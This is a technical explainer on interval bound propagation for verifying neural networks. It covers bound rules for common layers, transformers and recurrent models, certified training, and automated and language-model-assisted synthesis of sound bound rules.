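A neural network may contain millions of operations but only a few kinds, so a verifier needs a fairly short list of interval rules. Many of these rules give the exact range of each output. Most of the excess width in the bounds comes from storing the results in a box, which records a range for each number but not how the numbers depend on one another.

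### Linear layers

A linear layer turns a list of inputs x into y = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. To bound it, we write each input as a midpoint plus a deviation, xⱼ = mⱼ + dⱼ, with dⱼ between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Then

yᵢ = (Wm + b)ᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼdⱼ.

The last sum is largest when every dⱼ has size rⱼ and the same sign as its weight, which gives Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. It is smallest when all the signs are reversed. So the output box has

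new midpoint = Wm + b

new radius = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

For example, if x₁ is in [0, 1] and x₂ is in [−1, 2], both midpoints are 0.5 and the radii are 0.5 and 1.5. The output interval of 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 then has midpoint 3 · 0.5 − 2 · 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and radius 3 · 0.5 + 2 · 1.5 = 4.5, so the output lies in [−3.5, 5.5].

This rule needs two matrix products per layer, compared with one in an ordinary pass. Computing the two endpoints directly, with positive and negative weights handled separately, would take four. Linear layers account for most of the computation in a typical network, so Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, estimate that a whole IBP run takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes.

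The same rule covers convolutions and average pooling, which are linear layers with a particular pattern of weights. It also covers batch normalisation after training, because the layer then multiplies its inputs by fixed constants and adds fixed constants to the results.

Many networks also have *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. The addition rule is sound here but treats the two terms as unrelated. If x lies in [−1, 1] and the layer computes −x/2, the sum x − x/2 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], but adding the two intervals gives [−1.5, 1.5]. When the layer is linear, we can avoid this by adding 1 to the relevant weight before computing the bounds.

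### Activations and pooling

ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are monotone, so the endpoint rule applies to them. After a linear layer, a program converts midpoints and radii to endpoints, applies the activation to each endpoint, and converts back.

Max-pooling returns the largest number in a small window. Raising any input can't lower the result, so the result's lower bound is the largest of the inputs' lower bounds, and its upper bound is the largest of their upper bounds. For inputs in [0.2, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9] and [0.3, 0.4], the result is [0.3, 0.9].

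SiLU, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x, falls and then rises, much like GELU. Its derivative is the sigmoid of x times

k(x) = 1 + x · sigmoid(−x).

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* proves that k increases for x < 0 and is at least 1 for x ≥ 0, so SiLU has exactly one turning point. This point is near x = −1.278, where SiLU is just above −0.2785. The rule for GELU therefore also applies to SiLU, with −0.2785 as the safe minimum.

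### Softmax

Softmax turns a list of scores s₁, …, s_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(sᵢ) gives

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)), with the sum over all j other than i.

Each output therefore rises with its own score and falls with every other score. Its exact range runs from its value when its own score is at the lower end and all the others are at their upper ends to its value when its own score is at the upper end and all the others are at their lower ends.

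With two scores in [0, 1], the first softmax output runs from 1/(1 + e) to e/(e + 1), or about [0.27, 0.73]. If we evaluate the formula as written, the numerator lies in [1, e] and the denominator in [2, 2e], and dividing them gives about [0.18, 1.36]. This interval is sound but too wide, since no softmax output can exceed 1. It is too wide because the division rule treats the numerator and denominator as independent, so exp(s₁) can be large in one and small in the other.

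In float32, exp(z) overflows for z above about 88 and becomes zero for z below about −104, so programs first subtract the largest score from every score, which doesn't change the result. An interval program should not copy this step literally, because it can widen the bounds. If two scores lie in [0, 1], their maximum also lies in [0, 1], so the shifted scores get the interval [−1, 1], and even the exact softmax rule then returns about [0.12, 0.88].

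The remedy is to choose the corner first and then shift, using a separate shift for each bound. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) stably bounds the logarithm of the softmax and then exponentiates the bounds. In *FullCert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) give formulas of the same kind and prove that they are tight.

Even when the interval for each output is exact, the box formed by those intervals includes lists that don't add up to 1, as the outputs must. In an example from *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three outputs lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. From the intervals alone, the first and second could tie at 0.5. But the three lower ends already add up to 1, so the outputs must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is 0.2 larger than the second.

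### Root-mean-square normalisation

Networks often rescale a list of numbers between layers to keep their size under control. *RMSNorm* divides each number by the root mean square of the list:

yᵢ = xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε).

The constant ε, often 10⁻⁵, prevents division by zero. The layer then multiplies each result by a learned weight.

The argument for softmax works here with one change. Each output rises with its own input, even though that input also appears in the denominator, because its square is only part of the sum. The other inputs affect yᵢ only through their sizes. Larger ones pull yᵢ towards zero, which lowers a positive output and raises a negative one. For xᵢ in [l, u], this gives the exact range:

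- For the upper bound, set xᵢ = u. If u is positive, make the other inputs as small in size as their intervals allow. Otherwise make them as large as possible.
- For the lower bound, set xᵢ = l. If l is positive, make the others as large in size as possible. Otherwise make them as small as possible.

For two inputs in [1, 2], ignoring ε, the first output of RMS normalization ranges from 1/√2.5 to 2/√2.5, or about [0.63, 1.26]. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* chains separate rules for the square, mean, reciprocal square root and product. In this example, chaining gives the wider interval [1, 2] · [0.5, 1] = [0.5, 2].

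*MXNorm* (2026) proves that no output can exceed √N in size before the learned weight is applied, because the mean square of N numbers is at least xᵢ²/N. For two inputs, this limit is about 1.41, which narrows the chained result to [0.5, 1.41].

The exact rule narrows the interval much less when there are many inputs. If d input intervals are centered on values of equal size and have equal, very small radii, the chained interval is d/(d − 1) times as wide as the exact one, which is 1.6% wider for 64 inputs.

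A larger loss occurs before the rule is applied. If all the inputs grow by 1% together, RMSNorm returns almost the same list. A box specifies only that each input may vary by 1%, so it also contains lists in which one input grows while the rest shrink. Those lists change the output by almost 2%, and no rule given only the box can exclude them.

### Layer normalisation

*Layer normalisation* subtracts the mean μ of the list before dividing by the standard deviation:

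yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(variance + ε).

The layer subtracts the mean μ of its inputs, then applies a learned weight and adds a learned constant. The subtraction is linear, so we can bound it exactly by treating it as a linear layer. For two inputs in [0, 1], x₁ − μ equals (x₁ − x₂)/2 and lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Bounding μ first and then subtracting gives the wider interval [−1, 1].

The division is harder to bound than in RMSNorm. Each output still rises with its own input, but increasing another input no longer moves the output in a fixed direction. For the list 1, x₂, 0 with x₂ in [−1, 0.5], the first output is about 1.22 at both ends of the interval and 1.41 at x₂ = 0. A rule that evaluates only the endpoints would therefore return an unsound upper bound of 1.22.

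Chaining the rules for each step is safe, but the resulting interval can be very wide. If the interval for every xᵢ − μ contains zero, so does the interval for the variance, and the rule may then divide by √(10⁻⁵), which multiplies by about 316. The outputs are also bounded, however. If one deviation from the mean is t, the other d − 1 deviations add up to −t, so their squares add up to at least t²/(d − 1). Adding t² and dividing by d gives a variance of at least t²/(d − 1), so |yᵢ| can't exceed √(d − 1) before the learned weight and constant are applied.

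Zhang and colleagues use this limit to bound the output of each layer normalisation, however wide its input box is. This stops intervals from growing indefinitely as they pass through a deep network, but the limit is loose. In the language model GPT-2 small, where each vector has 768 numbers, the limit is about 27.7, whereas the root mean square of the outputs is about 1.

Another option is to change the network. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) removes the division from layer normalisation and keeps only the subtraction, weight and constant, which makes the layer linear. On two text datasets, models with this change had much tighter certified bounds than models with standard layer normalisation, and about the same accuracy. This helps when training a new network, but not when verifying one that already uses the division.

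### Attention

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, process a sequence of *tokens*, such as words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector. In an attention layer, linear maps turn each token's vector into three others, called a query, a key and a value. The layer then updates a token in three steps:

1. It multiplies the token's query by each token's key, entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by a constant. This gives one score for each key.
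2. It applies softmax to the scores, which gives the attention weights.
3. It returns the average of the values, using these weights.

A layer usually runs several such computations in parallel, called *heads*.

For step 1, the interval rules for products and sums can give loose bounds. They would be exact if all the entries of the query and key could vary independently, but the entries of a query all come from the same token. When a token attends to itself, its query and key also share inputs. In the simplest case, both equal x and the score is x · x, which the product rule bounds too loosely.

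This product also makes exact bounds hard to compute. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding a head's worst case over boxes is NP-hard even with two tokens, if the query and a key both vary. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always approximate this worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range when the score can vary by between 1.12 and 2.

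If the query is fixed, the problem becomes easy. Let token j have score sⱼ and value hⱼ, where hⱼ is a single number such as the value's effect on one label. The output exceeds some number λ exactly when

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) · (hⱼ − λ) > 0.

Each term now depends on only one token, so a program can maximise the terms separately and search for the λ at which the total reaches zero. Ataei shows that this takes polynomial time for boxes. When each token comes from an explicit list, such as a word's synonyms, the method also handles a varying query by trying each candidate query.

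For step 2, the softmax rule applies. It treats the scores as independent, although they all use the same query.

Step 3 gives looser bounds if we bound each weight separately. Suppose three scores lie in [0, 1] and the tokens have the fixed values 0, 1 and 2.

| Method | Bounds on the average |
|---|---|
| Multiply each weight's interval by its value and add | about [0.47, 1.73] |
| Also require the weights to add up to 1 | about [0.58, 1.42] |
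| Exact range for these score intervals | about [0.64, 1.36] |

The last row uses a rule from *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026). Raising one score moves the average steadily towards that token's value, so both extremes occur when each score is at an end of its interval. With K tokens there are 2ᴷ such combinations, but only K + 1 of them matter. To find the minimum, a program sorts the tokens by value from lowest to highest, gives the first few their highest scores and the rest their lowest, and tries every possible cutoff. In the example, the four candidates are 1, 0.64, 0.73 and 1.

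Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this rule into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. With pixel changes of up to 0.03 and images cut into 16 patches, the share of correctly classified images that the verifier certified rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, that share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

No rule that receives only score intervals and fixed values can be tighter than this one. In a real head, however, the values vary with the scores. Suppose one token has score x and value 1 − x, for x in [0, 1], and another has score and value 0. The output is (1 − x) · sigmoid(x), which falls from 0.5 to 0 as x increases. But the first token's weight lies in [0.5, 0.73] and its value in [0, 1], so the interval rules give [0, 0.73]. The upper bound is too high because it combines the weight at x = 1 with the value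 at x = 0.

Ataei argues that separate intervals can't avoid this loss. If the token had a second coordinate that controlled its value independently, the intervals would be the same but the output really could reach 0.73. A tighter method must therefore track how scores and values vary together.

### Measurements on larger transformers

Ataei's own method sets up an optimisation problem whose variables include the products of attention weights and token changes. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation size, as the mean value form's does, while the error of interval bounds on attention shrinks only linearly. On GPT-2 small, the method's bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These results cover one head at a time, with perturbations applied directly to the head's input vectors, so they don't certify the whole model.

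Zhang and colleagues describe each quantity by a polynomial in shared unknowns, which extends affine arithmetic and represents the query-key product exactly. They ask whether an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when the input changes slightly. Earlier work had classified two heads in GPT-2's first layer as detecting repeated names. For input changes of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified that the most-attended token stays the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only 1.7% of them for the other.

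The evidence is weaker for deeper layers, where Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error by sampling and multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call the results sound and found no counterexample in 450 checks, but multiplying a sampled maximum by a safety factor does not prove a bound.

### Recurrent layers

Some sequence models read tokens one at a time and update a running state. In Mamba, a recent design of this kind, each number in the state follows

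h ← a · h + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and both a and u depend on the current token. If a and u can take any values in their intervals, independently at each step, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of h after any number of steps. All the excess width then comes from computing the intervals for a and u.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* measured the looseness of IBP on small models trained on film reviews. Looseness is the drop that IBP computes in the winning score's lead, divided by the drop predicted from the network's true slopes for a tiny box. For ten models with updates like Mamba's, the median looseness stayed nearly level or fell slightly as the added context grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

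Older recurrent designs, the LSTM and GRU, use the previous state to compute several intermediate quantities, which then interact. Interval rules treat these quantities as unrelated, so the error builds up at every step. The largest change to a single token that IBP could certify was smaller for earlier tokens. At 16 tokens before the last, it was at most 0.012% of the change IBP could certify for the last token, and at 128 tokens before the last, IBP could certify no change.

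### From an input box to a certificate

Here is a complete run on a small network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two labels. The inputs are x₁ in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The hidden neurons and scores are

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂)

A = 2h₁ + h₂ and B = h₁ + 2h₂ + 0.1.

| Quantity | Midpoint | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 | [0.5, 1.1] |
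| −x₁ + 2x₂ | −0.1 | 0.3 | [−0.4, 0.2] |
| h₁ | 0.8 | 0.3 | [0.5, 1.1] |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | [0, 0.2] |
| A | 1.7 | 0.7 | [1.0, 2.4] |
| B | 1.1 | 0.5 | [0.6, 1.6] |

To certify label A, we need to show that the *margin* A − B is always positive. Subtracting the intervals gives a lower bound of 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, so certification fails.

As in the first toy network, the subtraction ignores what A and B have in common. TorchLean's *Verification*, a manual page for a neural network library in the proof checker Lean, illustrates this with the scores x and x − 0.1 for x in [0, 1]. The first score is always 0.1 higher, but subtracting the separate intervals, [0, 1] and [−0.1, 0.9], proves only that the margin is at least −0.9.

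To fix this, Gowal and colleagues fold the subtraction into the last linear layer. Both scores are linear functions of x, so we subtract their weights and constants before computing any bounds. The margin becomes (1 − 1)x + 0.1, which is exactly 0.1. In general, if the last layer has weights aⱼ and bⱼ for the two labels, bounding the scores separately gives the margin a radius of Σ(|aⱼ| + |bⱼ|)rⱼ. Folding reduces this to Σ|aⱼ − bⱼ|rⱼ.

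In the small network, folding gives A − B = h₁ − h₂ − 0.1. Its midpoint is 0.6 and its radius is 0.4, so the margin lies in [0.2, 1.0], which certifies label A for the whole input box. The lower bound is exact because x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3 give both the lowest h₁ and the highest h₂.

Bounds on the margin also help if the network ends with a softmax. The probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(B − A)), so a margin in [0.2, 1.0] gives a probability between about 0.55 and 0.73. The separate score intervals give the wider interval [0.35, 0.86]. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) states its softmax bounds in terms of score differences for this reason.

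Folding can't recover a dependence that an earlier layer has lost. Suppose two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x + 0.9), and the scores are their outputs. For x in [0, 1], the neurons get the intervals [1, 2] and [0.9, 1.9]. The folded margin is the first output minus the second, so its lower bound is again 1 − 1.9 = −0.9. Linear bounds would keep the dependence on x and give a lower bound of 0.1.

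### Training with interval bounds

A network trained in the ordinary way usually has very wide IBP bounds. The ten models with Mamba-like updates had a looseness between 508 and 178,000. For a tiny box, IBP multiplies the absolute values of the slopes along each path from input to output and adds up the products. This misses the cancellation in the network's actual response, where many paths have opposite signs.

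We can instead train the network to have narrow bounds. The bounds are computed with matrix products, absolute values and activations, so the usual training algorithm can adjust the weights to improve them. In 2018, Matthew Mirman and colleagues published DiffAI, which trained networks this way using boxes and richer descriptions such as zonotopes. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues showed that plain boxes could do better than more elaborate methods, given a suitable loss and a gradual schedule.

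Ordinary training minimises a *loss*, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Gowal and colleagues add a second loss for the worst case. They give the correct label its lowest possible score and every other label its highest, then compute the loss as usual. The loss falls as the correct score rises and rises with the others, so the result is at least as high as the loss on any input in the box. The total is

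κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss).

In the small network, the margin is 0.7 at the centre of the input box, so the ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−0.7)), or about 0.40. The folded lower bound on the margin is 0.2, which gives a worst-case loss of about 0.60. With κ = 1/2, the total is about 0.50. Without folding, the worst-case loss would be 1.04, and training would penalise the network for a misclassification that the folded bound rules out.

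At the start of training, the bounds of a deep network can be so wide that the worst-case loss is of little use. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with κ = 1 and a box of size zero. They slowly lower κ to 1/2 and widen the box to its full size, which can be larger than the one used for testing. Training needs new bounds at every step, so it helps that IBP takes little computation. On handwritten digits and small photographs, the method achieved the highest verified accuracy reported at the time.

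Certified training works by changing the network's weights. Weights whose effects cancel in an ordinary run still add to the interval's radius, so training on the worst-case loss favours weights that don't rely on cancellation. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, certified training reduced the looseness to between 1.65 and 2.01. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, treat interval bound propagation (IBP) as one case of a general method that can train with any differentiable abstract transformer. Later variants of IBP training split the input box during training or combine the bounds with adversarial examples (inputs chosen to fool the network).

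Training on a worst-case loss can also tighten the bounds on short texts without improving them on long ones. For example, in the recurrent update h ← a · h + (1 − a) · g, where g varies within a radius of 1, the radius of h after n tokens is 1 − aⁿ. With a = 0.9999, this radius is only 0.05 after 512 tokens, but it approaches 1 in a very long text. A loss computed on short texts therefore rewards the network for moving a closer to 1, which makes h change more slowly.

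In the first experiments of *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, IBP-trained Mamba models lost their certificates for unlimited context, mostly because of such slow channels. In a second study, a gentler schedule alone preserved most of the certificates, so the loophole doesn't always matter. Computing the loss from bounds that hold for any number of repetitions of a text closes the loophole, but two of the three Mamba models trained that way fell below 78% accuracy.

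Lorenz and colleagues apply interval arithmetic to training, to bound the effect of slight changes someone may have made to the training data. The weights become intervals too, so linear layers multiply intervals by intervals, using the product rule from ball arithmetic. Each training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient, and interval subtraction adds the radii, so the weight intervals can never shrink. The bounds are therefore tightest when training takes few steps, and they got their best results by starting from a network already trained on a small set of trusted data.

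## Adding, generating and proving rules for new operations in verification tools

A verification tool has only the rules that someone has coded into it, and writing them is slow and error-prone. Loris D'Antoni and co-authors report that the compiler framework LLVM still lacks rules for hundreds of its instructions after more than 20 years of development. Unsound rules have also caused LLVM and GCC, another major compiler, to produce wrong code. A developer can write a missing rule by hand or have a program search for it, but someone still has to prove that it is sound.

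### Writing a rule by hand

auto_LiRPA, a PyTorch library that Xu and colleagues published in 2020, computes interval and linear bounds for neural networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on it. Suppose a network uses the activation HardSwish,

h(x) = 0 for x ≤ −3, x(x + 3)/6 for −3 < x < 3, and x for x ≥ 3,

and the library has no rule for it. Adding one takes four steps:

1. auto_LiRPA traces the network on a sample input. This gives a graph whose nodes carry operation names from the ONNX file format.
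2. For each node, the library looks for a class that contains the operation's rules. It logs every node without one and stops with an error before computing any bounds.
3. The user writes the missing class. One method computes the ordinary function, another returns an interval, and a third handles linear bounds.
4. The user registers the class under the operation's name and builds the graph again.

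Like GELU, HardSwish dips below zero, reaching its minimum of −0.375 at x = −1.5. The interval method should return −0.375 as the lower bound if the input interval contains −1.5, and otherwise the smaller of the function's values at the two endpoints. The upper bound is always the larger of those two values. On [−2, 1], this gives about [−0.375, 0.667].

auto_LiRPA also has a shortcut for monotone functions. If the user sets a flag, the library applies the function to both endpoints and returns the results. It doesn't check that the function is monotone. On [−3, 0], the shortcut would give [0, 0] for HardSwish and miss the whole dip.

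For the linear method, the curve bends upwards on [−2, 1], so we can use the line through its endpoints as the upper bound and the tangent at the midpoint as the lower bound:

x/3 − 1/24 ≤ h(x) ≤ x/3 + 1/3.

The library works backwards from the output, so it passes this method the coefficient of h(x) in the quantity being bounded. For a lower bound on 0.5x − h(x), the method uses the upper line because h(x) has coefficient −1. This leaves x/6 − 1/3. Its minimum on [−2, 1] is −0.667, which is also the true minimum of 0.5x − h(x). Bounding 0.5x and h(x) separately would give a looser bound of −1.667.

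The same recipe is unsound on [2, 4]. The slope of HardSwish drops from 1.5 to 1 at x = 3, so the curve doesn't bend upwards over the whole interval. At that point, the line through the endpoints has the value 2.83, which is below h(3) = 3, so the line is not an upper bound. The class needs another case for such intervals. The simplest choice is two horizontal lines at the bounds from the interval method.

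An operation with no rule of its own may still run without an error, because PyTorch's exporter often replaces an operation with several simpler ones. GELU, for example, may be exported as a formula containing the error function. If every operation in the formula has a rule, auto_LiRPA evaluates the formula piece by piece, which gives loose bounds. To keep the original operation in one node, the user has to wrap the function and give it its own name in the exported graph.

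### Splitting a general operation

When the bounds are too loose to prove a property, a verifier can split an intermediate interval and bound each part separately. ReLU is easy to split because it is linear on each side of 0. HardSwish stays curved on most intervals, so the verifier also has to choose where to split and may need to split more than once.

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues, can split the input range of any operation with linear bounds and bound each part separately. Suppose we want to prove that 0.5x − h(x), whose true maximum is 0, stays below 0.1 on [−2, 1]. The lower line for h gives an upper bound of x/6 + 1/24, which reaches 0.208 at x = 1, so the proof fails. If we split the interval at −0.5 and draw a new tangent on each half, the upper bound falls to 0.052 on both, which proves the property.

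Halving the interval cut the error by a factor of four, as expected from quadratic convergence. For a product xy, halving the interval for x halves the largest error of each bounding plane.

In a large network, thousands of nodes may be candidates for splitting, and recomputing all the bounds for each one would take too long. GenBaB therefore uses the linear bounds it has already computed to estimate how much each split would help. A bad estimate wastes time but can't make the proof wrong, because the two halves always cover the original interval. The linear rule still has to be sound on every subinterval, and a mistake that never shows on wide intervals can appear after a few splits.

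### Reinterpreting JAX programs

The numerical library JAX can turn a Python function into a list of primitive operations. *immrax*, a toolkit by Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, goes through this list and replaces each primitive with its interval rule. The result is another JAX function, so users can compile it, run it on many boxes at once on a graphics processor, or differentiate the bounds. The toolkit is used mainly in control to bound the states a system can reach.

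A new activation usually needs no new rule here because JAX breaks it down into primitives that already have one. JAX defines HardSwish as x times max(0, min(x + 3, 6))/6. On [−2, 1], interval evaluation gives

[−2, 1] · [1/6, 2/3] = [−1.333, 0.667],

which is sound but reaches much too far down. In auto_LiRPA the user had to write a rule and got the exact range. In immrax the user writes nothing and gets a looser bound.

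immrax can tighten the result by applying JAX's automatic differentiation and bounding the derivative, as in the mean value form. On the narrow interval [−1.6, −1.4], expression evaluation gives [−0.427, −0.327]. The derivative lies in [−0.033, 0.033], so the mean value form gives [−0.378, −0.372], about 15 times narrower. On [−2, 1], however, it gives [−1.458, 1.042], which is worse than expression evaluation.

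Google DeepMind's jax_verify reinterprets JAX programs in a similar way to compute IBP and linear bounds, and AutoBound does the same for Taylor bounds. All three need a hand-written rule for each primitive, including any that JAX adds later. JAX programs can't control rounding direction, so rounding errors can make the bounds invalid even when every rule is correct.

### Searching for a rule

Kalita and colleagues' Amurth (2022) searches for a rule automatically. The user supplies the operation, the kind of description to use (such as intervals), and a small programming language in which Amurth writes the rule. Kalita (2024), a follow-up, says this was the first work to pose the synthesis problem in this form.

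Consider the absolute value, with a language that contains l, u, 0, minus signs, min and max. Amurth's search relies on two kinds of counterexample. If it tries [0, u], a checker can refute it with the input interval [−3, 1], since |−3| = 3 lies outside [0, 1]. The next candidate might be [0, max(−l, u)], which is sound. But on [2, 3] it returns [0, 3], although a sound rule in the same language can exclude everything below 2. The search can then arrive at

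[max(0, l, −u), max(−l, u)],

which is exact on every interval. If Amurth finishes, its result is sound for all inputs and no other sound rule in the language is more precise. It may never finish, though, and a poorly chosen language limits how tight the rule can be.

LinSyn, by Paulsen and Wang (2022), looks for two linear functions that bound an activation from below and above on one box. It proposes coefficients by optimisation, then uses the solver dReal to check whether the activation crosses either bound anywhere in the box. dReal handles functions such as exp by interval arithmetic, so LinSyn relies on existing interval rules to derive new linear ones. Each proof covers only one box, so a verifier has to repeat the search for every new input box, which can happen thousands of times in one run.

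ConstraintFlow (2024) is a language for writing the rules of neural network verifiers, and doesn't search for anything. In DeepPoly's format, each rule returns two numbers and two linear functions. For the absolute value on an interval with l < 0 < u, they are

0, max(−l, u), x, and ((u + l)x − 2ul)/(u − l).

On [−1, 3], for example, the upper line is x/2 + 3/2. ConstraintFlow's checker, ProveSound, treats l, u and x as unknowns and gives the problem to Z3, a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver. An SMT solver tries to find values that meet a list of conditions or prove that none exist, but it can give up. Here the conditions are that x lies in [l, u] and |x| violates at least one of the four bounds. If Z3 proves that no such values exist, the rule is sound on every box. Any values it finds are a counterexample. A separate compiler turns the rule into a program that a verifier can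 run.

A program can also search within a family of rules that are all sound. Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2025) construct such families automatically for a broad class of descriptions based on linear inequalities. A simple example is the family of lower bounds αy for ReLU, with α between 0 and 1. Suppose a verifier needs a lower bound on max(0, y) − 0.3y for y in [−1, 2]. With α = 1 it gets −0.7, with α = 0 it gets −0.6, and with α = 0.3 it gets 0, which is exact. The verifier can use the gradient of the final bound to search for the best α.

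AbsEvolve, the system in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient Guided Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, applies gradient-guided search to program analysis. This kind of search can stop at any point because every intermediate rule is sound, so the user can trade time for precision by choosing the number of gradient steps. AbsEvolve reached the most precise results up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods.

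| System | What it searches | What establishes soundness | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amurth | Programs in a small language | Automatic checker | All boxes |
| LinSyn | Coefficients of two lines | dReal | One box |
| ConstraintFlow | Nothing | ProveSound, using Z3 | All boxes |
| AbsEvolve | Parameters of a sound family | Construction of the family | All inputs, for every parameter value |

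### Rules proposed by language models

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses language models to write the rules in ConstraintFlow's language. The prompt contains the language's grammar, a description of the bounds to return and two finished examples. The model generates several candidates. A parser checks each one for errors such as undefined names, and a second model tries to repair those that fail. ProveSound then searches for a counterexample. If it proves a candidate sound, the search ends. Otherwise, the least unsound candidate and its counterexamples are added to the next prompt.

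The main example is HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to x = −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 3, and stays there. For an interval [l, u] that extends past both corners, the model Llama 4 Maverick generated the line from (l, 0) to (u, 1) as both the lower and the upper bound. On [−4, 4] this is the line x/8 + 1/2. Neither bound is valid, because the line is below the function at x = 3 (0.875 instead of 1) and above it at x = −3 (0.125 instead of 0).

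To measure how unsound a candidate is, the program samples points in each counterexample box and computes how far the function lies outside the bounds. It multiplies each violation by a weight that is larger where the function is steeper, and takes the maximum. On [−4, 4] the largest violation is 0.125 and its weight is about 0.114, so the score is about 0.014. The box [−5, 4] gives 0.023, the largest value among the example's three boxes, so this is the candidate's score.

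In this case, a correct upper line runs from (l, 0) to the corner (3, 1), and a correct lower line runs from the corner (−3, 0) to (u, 1). One candidate used both lines but failed because of a stray factor of l in a different case. ProveSound found a counterexample on [−4, 2], where the candidate's upper bound at x = 1.5 was −5/18, although HardSigmoid is 3/4 there. A rule that passed used the constants 0 and 1 instead of the two slanted lines, which is sound but discards all information about x.

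Gu and colleagues prove that the search reaches a sound rule after a limited number of successful steps, provided that each step lowers the cost by more than 0.0001. For a starting cost of 0.023, the limit is 230 steps. But the theorem gives little assurance that the search will succeed, because nothing guarantees that a language model will produce even one such step. The sampled cost can also be zero for an unsound rule if the samples miss the violation, which is why the solver makes the final check.

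GPT-5 found a sound HardSigmoid rule without any counterexamples. GPT-4o needed several rounds, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed considerably more. These results are the best of repeated runs, with models from 2024 and 2025. The published version of *SAIL* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2026) reports that GPT-5's best runs took 9 seconds for ReLU and about seven and a half minutes for HardSwish. The prompt gave the model some help with HardSwish by including ready-made functions for x(x + 3)/6 and for the slope of a line through two points on that curve.

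In a test without the cost function, most of Llama 4 Maverick's rules were unsound. The model received only the repair messages about invalid code, so it apparently lost the counterexamples as well. The comparison shows that feedback about soundness helps, but it doesn't show how much a numerical cost adds to a plain counterexample.

### How tight the generated rules are

Gu and colleagues then used GPT-5's rules to verify image classifiers. The table gives the share of correctly classified digits that the verifier could certify when every pixel may change by up to 0.005. Each of the six networks has three or five layers of 100 neurons.

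| Activation | Network | Generated rule | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardTanh | 5 × 100, certified training | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| HardTanh | 3 × 100 | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| HardSigmoid | 3 × 100 | 23.2% | none |
| HardSwish | 3 × 100 | 19.0% | none |
| GELU | 3 × 100 | 94.0% | none |
| ELU | 3 × 100 | 14.0% | none |

Gu and colleagues report that, where a hand-written rule existed, the generated rule was the same except for notation. The other activations had no hand-written rule to compare with, so a low share could come from either the network or the generated rule.

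For ELU, the rule is at least part of the cause. ELU equals x for positive x and eˣ − 1 for negative x. On negative intervals, GPT-5's lower line is the constant −1. The line y = x is also a sound lower bound, and on [−0.2, −0.1] it is at most 0.02 too low, while the constant is more than 0.8 too low.

The GELU rule has a related weakness. On positive intervals, its bounding lines are x/2 and x. These are 0.5 apart at x = 1 however narrow the interval is, so splitting the interval wouldn't bring them closer.

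There are also reasons to be cautious about the figures. Most of the percentages for digit images are exact fractions with a denominator of 99 or 100, which suggests that they come from one batch of 100 images. For colour photographs, the 2025 version allows one pixel to change by 0.8, while the 2026 version allows 8/255, about 1/25 as much. Yet both versions report the same percentages, to four digits, for several GELU networks. At least one version probably states the wrong perturbation size or reports old results.

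### The error in the GELU rule

Z3 could not check the rules for GELU, ELU or the sigmoid because these functions involve exponentials or the error function. Gu and colleagues verified the rules by hand and wrote the counterexamples themselves. The GELU rule they accepted consists of a lower line, an upper line and two numbers. They state that GELU is monotonic and therefore use GELU(l) and GELU(u) as the two numbers.

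On [−2, 0], this gives the same wrong interval as the endpoint rule, [−0.046, 0], which leaves out GELU(−1), about −0.159. On [−3, −1], the result isn't a valid interval, because the lower bound of −0.004 is above the upper bound of −0.159. A verifier using the first interval could certify that GELU(x) + 0.1 is positive for every x in [−2, 0], which is false at x = −1.

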